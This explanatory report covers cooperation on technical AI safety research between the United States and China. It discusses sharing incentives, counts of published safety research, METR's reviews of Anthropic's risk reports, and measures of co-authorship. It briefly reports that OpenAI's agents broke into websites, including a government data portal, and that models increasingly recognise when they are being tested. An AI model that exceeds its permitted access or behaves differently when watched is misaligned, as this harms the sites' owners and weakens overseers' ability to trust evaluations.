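# International collaboration on technical AI safety research between rival states: open publication, prizes and exchanges

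## What cross-border AI safety research is and who takes part

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for danger and limiting harm. Like most computer science, it spreads easily between countries through papers, shared code, conferences and visits, even between the United States and China, whose governments are competing for the lead in AI. Researchers and officials in both countries have reasons to share this work, because an accident with a powerful AI system may cause harm outside the country that built it. But a finding that makes a system safer can also make it more capable, which gives them reason to withhold some of it.

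### The research

Most political interest is in frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability at the time. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of human control over a system; and systemic effects, such as effects on jobs. Frontier safety research is technical AI safety research on the severe risks of frontier models.

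A test for dangerous capability might check whether a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. In one common design, a human uplift study, testers give one group of volunteers the model and another only ordinary internet access. Both groups attempt the same planning tasks, and the uplift is the difference in how far they get. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. They also warn that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

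One method for reading a model's internal state uses the long lists of numbers the model computes while producing each answer. Researchers record these numbers when the model answers truthfully and when it follows an instruction to answer falsely, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new questions, it can flag false answers that look plausible. But it may have learned to detect something else, such as the instruction to lie.

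The third example is a check on how much computing power a training run used. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved, times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Two states that agreed to report or limit large runs would need a way to confirm these figures without taking each other's word for them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues describe the methods as nascent in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Devices built into the hardware would have to survive physical tampering, or inspectors would have to back them up with spot checks on chip shipments.

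Some safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model toward the answers they prefer, makes models both better behaved and more useful. Such a finding is called dual-use because it helps both safety and capability, or both protection and harm. Developers therefore have to choose whether to publish a finding or withhold it. Open publication means releasing it to anyone, with enough detail to use it. Withheld research is finished or usable work that its developer keeps internal or shares only with selected parties.

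### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

People use "coordination" and "collaboration" loosely, and even the academic literature has not settled on definitions, but Bucknall and colleagues offer workable ones. Coordination means that parties work in parallel toward an agreed goal. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union did this in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, where they affirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses but set up no joint work. Collaboration means that the parties do the work jointly, as American and British government testers did when they examined OpenAI's model o1 before its release.

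Cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration, and a long relationship usually contains some of each. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists collaborated on the Joint Verification Experiment, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped bring into force a treaty under which each side kept its own tests below an agreed size, which was coordination. The difference matters to organisers because parties can coordinate by exchanging no more than a text, while collaboration usually gives the other side access to people, code or models.

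### Who takes part

Frontier developers own their models and so decide who may study them closely. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study, so researchers in either country can test a probe on them without asking permission. Companies on both sides have also made safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and in 2024 a first batch of 17 companies signed voluntary commitments from a Chinese government think tank. Direct contact between the two sides seems more limited. The companies that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and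 OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer.

Most of the visible cross-border work happens at universities. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Universities also house the institutes that run track-two dialogues, which are meetings of scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Tsinghua University in Beijing does both. Two of its scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its Center for International Security and Strategy has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

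AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Some have been renamed as politics changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, is now the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. China has no single equivalent, but the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, has presented itself as the counterpart since 2025. The institutes' most distinctive work is joint testing, in which several of them test the same model by an agreed method and compare results. They formed an international network for this purpose in 2024, which did not initially include China.

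Philanthropic funders pay for academic research, prizes and dialogues that governments will not or cannot fund. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety, and others include the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. A foundation can act faster than a ministry and without waiting for a summit, but it must obey the law in both countries. American funding for a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese funding for an American one, can also raise suspicion in either country.

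Go-between states keep working relations with both rivals and can offer a venue, a tool or a signature from a neutral party. Singapore is the usual example. Its AI Verify Foundation built Project Moonshot, a software kit for testing models (unrelated to the Chinese company), which the network of institutes used in a pilot exercise alongside Britain's kit, Inspect. Singapore has also hosted a scientific exchange that included researchers from both rival states. Such intermediaries are useful when one government stays away. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists China and Singapore, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers. American companies and professors still took part.

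### Why rivals share, and why they hold back

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides stood to gain from avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that states also cooperate to share costs that none wants to bear alone, as on the International Space Station, or to reduce uncertainty about each other's behaviour, as with the observation flights of the Open Skies Treaty.

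Rival states have similar reasons to cooperate on AI safety. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A method that stops agents from doing this protects each country when the other's companies use it.

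The difficulty is that sharing a safety method may also improve the recipient's capabilities. Suppose that two states, A and B, each hold one unpublished safety result and decide whether to share it with the other. A shared result makes the recipient's systems safer, which is worth *b* to the recipient and also *b* to the giver, because an accident in one state can harm the other. If the result also contains a capability gain, the recipient gains *g* and the giver loses an advantage of the same size. In the table, *b* is 3 and *g* is either small or large. The numbers are only illustrative.

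| A's choice | B's choice | Small capability gain (*g* = 1) | Large capability gain (*g* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Share | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |
| Share | Withhold | A 2, B 4 | A −2, B 8 |
| Withhold | Share | A 4, B 2 | A 8, B −2 |
| Withhold | Withhold | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

When the gain is small, A does better by sharing whatever B does, getting 6 instead of 4 if B shares and 2 instead of 0 if B withholds. The same is true for B, so both share. When the gain is large, A does better by withholding whatever B does, getting 8 instead of 6 if B shares and 0 instead of −2 if B withholds. The same is again true for B, so both withhold and get 0, though each would get 6 if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing is the better choice only if *b* is larger than *g*. In that case a state should share even with a rival that gives nothing back, which describes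 the nuclear locks fairly well.

In real cases, the state in the lead usually has more to give away, and neither side knows *g* beforehand. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that President Trump said in September 2026 he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A lead can also make cooperation easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more leeway to approve talks on AI. Repeated dealings help somewhat, because each state can respond to withheld research by withholding its own, and that prospect may deter both. But this works only if states notice when research is withheld, which is inherently difficult.

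Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperation between rivals: faster progress in dangerous capabilities everywhere, a relative gain for the rival, exposure of other sensitive information, and opportunities for sabotage or misuse. For example, a rival with access to a model for joint testing could distill it, which means training another model on its outputs.

Sharing a piece of research is therefore in both states' interest only under fairly demanding conditions. Each state has to be safer when the other uses the result, which is plausible for a method that keeps agents under control and much less so for one that makes a chatbot more polite to customers. The recipient needs its own reasons to adopt the result, because research has to be applied to protect anyone. It also has to be able to check the result, or it will suspect a hidden flaw. Finally, the giver must value the added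 protection more than any capability or secrets it gives away. A method for checking training compute does well on this last condition, since knowing how to confirm the size of a run doesn't help build a better model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would once have done badly on it, but developers everywhere now use the technique, so explaining the basic method gives nothing away.

Open publication calls for even more caution than sharing research with a rival state, because criminals and terrorists can read it too. Two governments could both benefit from sharing a detailed test for bioweapons knowledge, but publishing it online could still be harmful.

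### The political setting and the order of the tasks

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The dialogue then stopped under the new Trump administration. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described that administration as not particularly interested. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a new dialogue. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed in Washington on a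 channel for AI incidents, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next dialogue session would be on 27 November. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year was days away.

The sections below roughly follow the order in which someone setting up or judging a collaboration would face each task. It makes sense to first measure how much frontier safety research developers publish and how much of it crosses borders, since there is little point in paying for an exchange of what is already public. The next tasks are choosing research that rivals can share and deciding what to release. Legal checks follow, including the American rule on deemed exports, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even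 inside the United States. Only after that is it worth designing a prize, a shared fund, a scientific exchange or a joint test between governments. The last section covers how much of this the evidence supports.

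## Measuring how much frontier safety research is published

"How much frontier safety research is published" can mean either the share of published AI research that is about safety (the safety share) or the share of developers' finished safety research that is open to outsiders (the published share). Anyone with a list of papers can calculate the safety share. Calculating the published share also requires knowing how much finished safety research developers have withheld, and usually only the developers know that.

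Someone planning an exchange between rival states mostly needs the published share, meaning the fraction of finished safety projects that are published, because it indicates how much a partner could offer beyond what is already online. People tend to quote the safety share, the fraction of published AI papers that are about safety, because it is the figure they have. This is risky because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 AI papers in a year, 50 of them about safety, while developers withhold another 50 finished safety projects. The safety share is 5% and the published share is 50%. If the next year brings 100 safety papers out of 1,000 but 300 withheld projects, the safety share doubles to 10% and the published share falls to 25%.

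### Safety papers at the main conferences

The most useful recent count of the safety share covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. In 2026 a research team collected all 55,794 papers accepted by these conferences since 2019, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers into four classes by title and abstract: AI safety (frontier and misalignment risks); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research.

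| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share rose about 25-fold in seven years, particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, and it is similar at all three conferences. Mistakes by the language model are unlikely to explain the rise. The model labelled only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety research, so even if all nine labels were wrong, it wrongly labelled only about 0.3% of that year's papers as safety research. At the same error rate, about 40 of the 999 papers labelled as safety research in 2026 would be false positives. The rate may have gone up since 2019, though, because many more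 papers now deal with language models and fall near the boundary between safety and ordinary reliability work. The team acknowledges that this boundary is fuzzy and has published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning on individual papers so that others can check them.

Some of the rise could also reflect a change in how researchers describe their work. The model received only titles and abstracts, and an author who would have described a method as improving robustness in 2020 might now call it AI safety.

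The breakdown by subfield matters more to anyone interested in severe risks. Four subfields make up 73% of the total: interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model (657 papers); alignment training, which tries to instil the intended behaviour (457); adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail (298); and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (286). Only 55 papers deal with evaluating dangerous capabilities, 53 with monitoring, 34 with scheming and deception, and 3 with biological risk. Another 9 deal with control, which aims to prevent damage even from a model that is trying to cause it, and 5 with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

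Together these six small subfields have 159 papers, or 0.3% of all the papers the conferences accepted. That is a low estimate of frontier safety research, since some interpretability work is also aimed at severe risks. Adding the papers on safeguards (199) and on scalable oversight (164), or supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check, brings the total to 522, or 0.9%. The safety share in this dataset is therefore 0.3%, 0.9% or 4.2%, depending on how broadly safety research is defined.

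A broader definition gives a far larger total. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. It puts these at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference count has 585 for the same years. Much of the gap must come from ETO's wider range of publications, but ETO also defines safety much more loosely. The two totals therefore can't be meaningfully compared, for example to argue that the field has grown or shrunk.

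The conference team also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to companies, safety organisations and funders. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies had authors on at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 papers, fewer than the 48 led by MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one organisation or funder on the team's list. The team considers this a lower bound because the search could miss credits in appendices, but the share of papers with such a link has fairly clearly fallen, from five of the nine safety papers from 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve.

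Most of the growth is therefore coming from researchers outside the established safety organisations, many of them presumably academics, who have strong reasons to publish. This is good for open science, but it is weak evidence of whether frontier developers publish their own findings. Conference data also omit much of what developers release, because safety researchers often use preprints, workshop papers, technical reports and blog posts.

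### What the companies publish

In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation, and they checked titles and abstracts by hand. They found 80 papers, fewer than three a month from the three companies combined.

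The papers were concentrated in a few areas. Thirty-one dealt with improving human feedback, an approach that also makes products more useful, 19 with interpretability, nine with safety evaluations and one with model organisms. Delaney and colleagues found none on controlling models that a developer doesn't trust, and none on risks from interactions between AI systems. The conference count includes a handful of papers on control and model organisms, which suggests that some of these areas still had few published papers in 2026, at least at conferences.

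Delaney and colleagues corrected their count after publication because a fault in their code had excluded some relevant papers. They also noted that their method left out unpublished research and anything the companies had made public in a form other than a paper, a larger limitation that no correction could fix. To compensate, they considered how much each line of research would help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful. This is a sensible way to guess where hidden work might be, but it can't measure how much there is.

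*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) also included blog posts. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's website since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Another language model, Gemini, estimated from the titles alone the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It was clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

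This result is much weaker than the conference count. The author points out that a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in a paper index are different kinds of thing. The uncertainty ranges for the companies also overlap or nearly do, and titles are weak evidence of what research is about. The fall at Anthropic may partly reflect where the author looked. One reader noted that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed, and used a language model to list 15 examples. If half of the original sample of 86 had been about safety, adding these 15 would raise the share from 50% to 57%. The author accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

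Another reader made the more basic objection that the relevant measure is how much of a company's work on frontier language models goes into safety, and companies publish little of that work. They rarely release research that would help others build more capable models, but many still publish commercially useful safety research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science research, which makes its safety share look smaller but has no bearing on how it treats its frontier models. The author replied that one might at least expect successful results to appear after about six months. The reader answered that only non-public data could settle the matter.

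The safety share of a company's publications is poor evidence of how hard it works on safety, because the share also depends on how much the company publishes about its other work. Suppose a company finishes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year and publishes 10 of each. Safety makes up 50% of its publications but only 20% of its work. The next year it does the same research but publishes only 5 of the capability projects. Safety now makes up 67% of its publications, so the company looks more committed to safety, although it has only become more secretive about capabilities. A falling share, like the one at Anthropic, could equally result from a company announcing more of its products.

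### Bounds on the published share

The published share is *P* / (*P* + *U*), where *P* is the number of finished safety projects that a developer has published and *U* is the number it has withheld. Suppose a company has published 50 safety papers, and outsiders can estimate only that it has withheld between 10 and 200 projects of similar size.

| Published (*P*) | Unpublished (*U*) | Published share |
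|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 50 | 200 | 20% |

If the company has published 83% of its safety research, a foreign partner that has read its papers already knows most of what it could learn, and effort is probably better spent on something other than an exchange, such as joint testing. If the company has published only 20%, most of its safety knowledge is private, and access to even a small part of it could be valuable. Public data don't show which is the case.

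Counting the papers more carefully barely helps, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from *U*, the number of unpublished projects. If the true number of published papers is between 45 and 55, the published share is between 18% and 22% with 200 unpublished projects, and between 82% and 85% with 10.

Outsiders can sometimes lower the upper bound on the published share. Developers often mention internal tests, monitoring tools and training methods without describing them in enough detail for anyone else to use. If a search of the company's documents turns up 30 such projects, *U* is at least 30 and the published share is at most 50/80, or 63%. Raising the lower bound requires information from inside the company, because it may have any number of projects that it has never mentioned.

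### What reviewers with private access have found

A few outsiders have seen some of this private information. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several companies' internal evidence about risk. Its reviews let readers compare what a company tells the public with what it knows. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on openness so far, though none of the reviews includes a count of unpublished research.

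A count of conference papers would miss some work that is safety research by any ordinary definition. The clearest case is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in redacted form in August. The report covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A long appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company and includes evaluations of how well the monitoring works.

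In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

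That last finding bears most directly on openness, because someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of an important safeguard. Leaving the examples out favoured Anthropic, whatever its reasons for doing so. An outsider who assumed that the company's unpublished safety work was similar to the published part would have been wrong.

The case is limited evidence. The review was fairly light and relied on a single document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change while it checked the text. The withheld examples are still private, so other researchers can't judge whether they justify the conclusion.

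METR went further in November with two publications about the speed of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). This time the redactions were heavy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the reviewers could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers.

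The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again compared public and private evidence. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL also quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

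*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of one claim by Anthropic. Publicly, the company wrote in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was technically true, but readers would have come away with a lower number in mind.

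Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

Private access doesn't always reveal such a gap. From February to March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because an account of how agents could escape control helps a competitor much less than an account of how to do AI research faster. If so, the published share will vary by topic as well as by company, and a single figure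 for a company could be misleading.

The public text can also fail to support its own claims. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, METR used additional private material and still concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

Anthropic appears so often because it has let reviewers in, while companies that refuse access leave no such record, so this record doesn't show that Anthropic is unusually secretive. The reviews also cover only American companies. Anyone comparing developers in rival states will need similar access in China or will have to accept much more uncertainty about Chinese developers.

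### How to make a defensible estimate

An estimate should start with a written definition of the field, including examples of work that falls just outside it. For frontier safety research, the definition might include tests of whether a model can help people make biological weapons and exclude work on making chatbots more polite. Interpretability is the hardest area to classify, and because it is the largest subfield, whether to include it can change the estimate more than anything else. It is best to report figures for both a narrow and a broad definition.

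The next step, before counting any papers, is to decide which companies, dates and sources to cover and how to attribute papers to companies. Google DeepMind has 42 conference papers if the company must have led the work and 107 if one author from the company is enough. Either rule is reasonable, but the same one has to apply to every company and every year. For a comparison between countries, the search also has to cover Chinese-language publications and websites, or Chinese developers will appear to publish less than they do.

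If a language model sorts the papers, people need to check both the papers it accepted and the papers it rejected. Checking only the accepted ones is a common mistake. In the conference count, the model accepted 2,328 papers and rejected 53,466. Suppose two researchers read a random sample of 300 accepted papers and agree that 85% are about safety, which implies about 1,980 safety papers among all those accepted. They then read 1,000 rejected papers and find five that the model should have accepted. At that rate, the model missed about 270 safety papers in total. The corrected count is about 2,250, close to the original because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

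This estimate rests on only five papers, however. By the usual statistical formula, the true number of missed papers could be from about 90 to 620, which puts the safety share between 3.7% and 4.7%. The researchers can narrow this range by reading more rejected papers on truthfulness, reliability and explainability, which is probably the class most prone to mistakes.

Papers are only part of the record, so the estimate should also draw on a sample of company blogs, risk reports and system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards they added. A reader should sort each piece of research in them by whether it describes a method fully enough for others to use, gives a result without the method, or only mentions that the work exists. Only the first kind counts as open publication. The others belong in *U* or in a separate category for partial release.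 The same project often appears as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper, and it should count once. Releasing an open-weight model doesn't count as publishing the safety research behind it, because outsiders can study the model without learning how the developer tested it.

The last task is to ask developers for internal counts, which need not reveal titles or methods. These could be the number of safety projects a company finished in a given year, and how many it released in full, in part and not at all. The request should define a project, for example as at least one month of a researcher's time that ended in a written internal report. It should also cover a year that ended at least 12 months ago, so that papers still awaiting publication aren't mistaken for withheld research. If a company reports 90 finished projects, with 50 released in full and 15 in part, its published share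 is 56%, or 72% counting partial releases.

Companies have an incentive to overstate the share of their safety research that they publish, and could do so by splitting published work into many small projects and combining unpublished work into a few large ones. Asking for researcher-months as well as project counts makes this harder, and so does having an independent reviewer check some of the entries. METR's terms with Anthropic are a useful model for such a review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. If a company refuses to provide any counts, its published share should be reported as a range, such as 20% to 63%, with the assumptions behind each end.

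Several signs show that an estimate has gone wrong. If well-known papers are missing, the search is probably at fault, as it was for Delaney and colleagues, so before running the code it is worth listing 20 or 30 papers that the search must find. If a category has no papers at all, the search terms may not match the words that researchers use. A sudden change in a trend may only mean that a company redesigned its website or started a new index. If adding one more blog to the sample changes the ranking of companies, the sample was too small to rank them. Raw totals for 2026 are not comparable with those for 2025 until NeurIPS is included. Anyone who gives the published share as a single exact figure without an internal count has either guessed the number of unpublished projects or calculated the safety share by mistake.

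## Measuring how much of the research crosses borders

Publication makes a finding available in every country, but it doesn't show whether researchers elsewhere use it or know the people behind it. Evidence of that can come from joint authorship, citations between countries, and researchers who move from one country to another. These reflect different kinds of contact, so an organiser who relies on only one can badly misjudge how much contact already exists.

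### What each measure misses

Joint authorship is the easiest form of collaboration to count, because papers list their authors' institutions. It usually means people exchanged drafts, data or code. But a simple count gives the same weight to a two-person project and a forty-author paper with one author in Beijing. It also classifies authors by institution rather than nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American, and one professor with posts in both countries is enough to make a paper count as international.

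Citations show influence between people who have never met, which a count of joint papers would miss. Such influence seems to be common in Chinese safety research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz recounts the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in July 2026, where speakers credited METR, the British AI Security Institute and several Western nonprofits with prior work that had inspired their own. Citations still miss work that people read but don't cite. Labenz also mentions a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to report every day on the American safety debate.

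Researchers who move carry know-how that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Movement is the hardest of the three to measure. Analysts can compare the addresses a researcher lists on successive papers, but this misses short visits and anyone who hasn't published in both places. The Tsinghua hub intends to send students abroad and host foreign residents, and a European professor on its founding board is moving to Beijing. No one seems to keep a regular count of safety researchers who move between the United States and China.

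### The United States and China in AI research as a whole

The most thorough recent study, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), uses the first two measures. It covers about 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, taken from OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, and 1.2 million papers from other fields that cite them. For each year and each pair of countries, it counts the papers with authors in both countries and the citations between the two countries' papers.

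Raw counts mostly reflect size. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia. But France accounted for 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5% of Italy's, so the Tunisian tie is stronger relative to what Tunisia does. To allow for this, Gallo and colleagues compared the real network with 500 random ones for each year. The random networks keep, on average, each country's number of partners and total number of collaborations, but otherwise shuffle who works with whom. Closeness is then a z-score:

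*z* = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation across the random networks

The score is positive when two countries work together more than their totals would predict, and negative when they work together less. The researchers calculated a second score for citations in the same way.

The United States and China have had more joint papers and more mutual citations than any other pair of countries since 2008, and both numbers have kept rising. But the expected numbers rose faster, so both measures have fallen relative to expectation since the 2000s. This can happen even if no partnership ends. If China doubles its joint papers with the United States while quadrupling those with every other country, the American share of China's joint papers falls.

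In the main version of the random networks, the standard deviation for a pair with many joint papers is about as large as the expected number. A pair that writes 70% of the expected number therefore scores about −0.3, and a pair that wrote nothing together would score only about −1, so no shortfall between two large countries could reach the usual significance threshold of two standard deviations. The evidence for divergence is instead the steady trend and the results from two other ways of building the random networks. Both gave the same result, and the one that corrects for the wide spread showed a stronger divergence.

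The citation score has a different weakness, because it adds up citations in both directions. If Chinese papers cite American ones 900 times and American papers cite Chinese ones 100 times, the total is 1,000, the same as if each side had cited the other 500 times. An organiser would want to know about such an imbalance, since it may mean American researchers are missing useful Chinese work.

The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the current interest in frontier safety. Visa and research-security rules may have widened the gap since then, but they can't easily explain why it opened in the 2000s.

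### Where third countries stand

Gallo and colleagues also sorted the 30 countries with the most AI papers by whether their ties with each rival had strengthened or weakened between 2000 and 2021. They did the same with a second baseline, which creates random networks by repeatedly taking two joint papers and swapping their partners. Unlike the main baseline, it keeps each country's total exactly the same in every network. The table shows some of the countries for which the study gives both results.

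| Countries | Main baseline | Partner-swapping baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Closer to the US, further from China | Same |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Closer to China, further from the US | Same |
| France, Israel, Netherlands | Closer to both | Closer to only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Closer to both | Closer to neither |
| Australia, Spain | Closer to China | Closer to neither |

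The first two rows are fairly reliable, but whether any country appears as a bridge depends entirely on the baseline. With partner-swapping, no country moved closer to both rivals. The researchers trust their main baseline more, because nobody knows how many swaps are enough to shuffle a network properly, and swaps between pairs with many joint papers rarely go through. That preference is reasonable, but a result that depends on the baseline is a weak basis for choosing a host country.

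The labels also describe the direction of change, not the level of collaboration. India moved sharply away from the United States, yet the two still collaborate far more than chance would predict. Singapore, the usual go-between, is among the countries that moved closer to China and away from the United States under the main baseline, but not under the other. Neither result shows that American researchers are unwelcome in Singapore or work there less than before.

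From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The 17 include Hong Kong, which the study treats separately from mainland China, so a paper by authors in Hong Kong and Shenzhen counts as international.

### How China can be both the largest partner and a distant one

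For safety research, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American papers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. Both findings are compatible with the finding that the two countries are drifting apart, as the invented figures below show.

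| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American safety papers | 200 | 1,000 |
| With no foreign co-author | 150 | 700 |
| With a British co-author | 15 | 80 |
| With a Chinese co-author | 12 | 120 |
| Expected with a Chinese co-author | 13 | 180 |

In the later year China is the United States' largest foreign partner, and the number of joint papers has grown tenfold. But 70% of American papers are purely domestic, and joint papers have fallen from 92% of the expected number to 67%. China has so many researchers that it could rank ahead of Britain and the other foreign partners even if its tie to the United States were fairly weak.

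The two studies also cover different papers, so the tie in safety research could be stronger or weaker than in AI generally. Adding up the percentages for individual countries in the safety data would overstate the share of American papers with a foreign co-author, because a paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain.

### Calculating the expected number of joint papers

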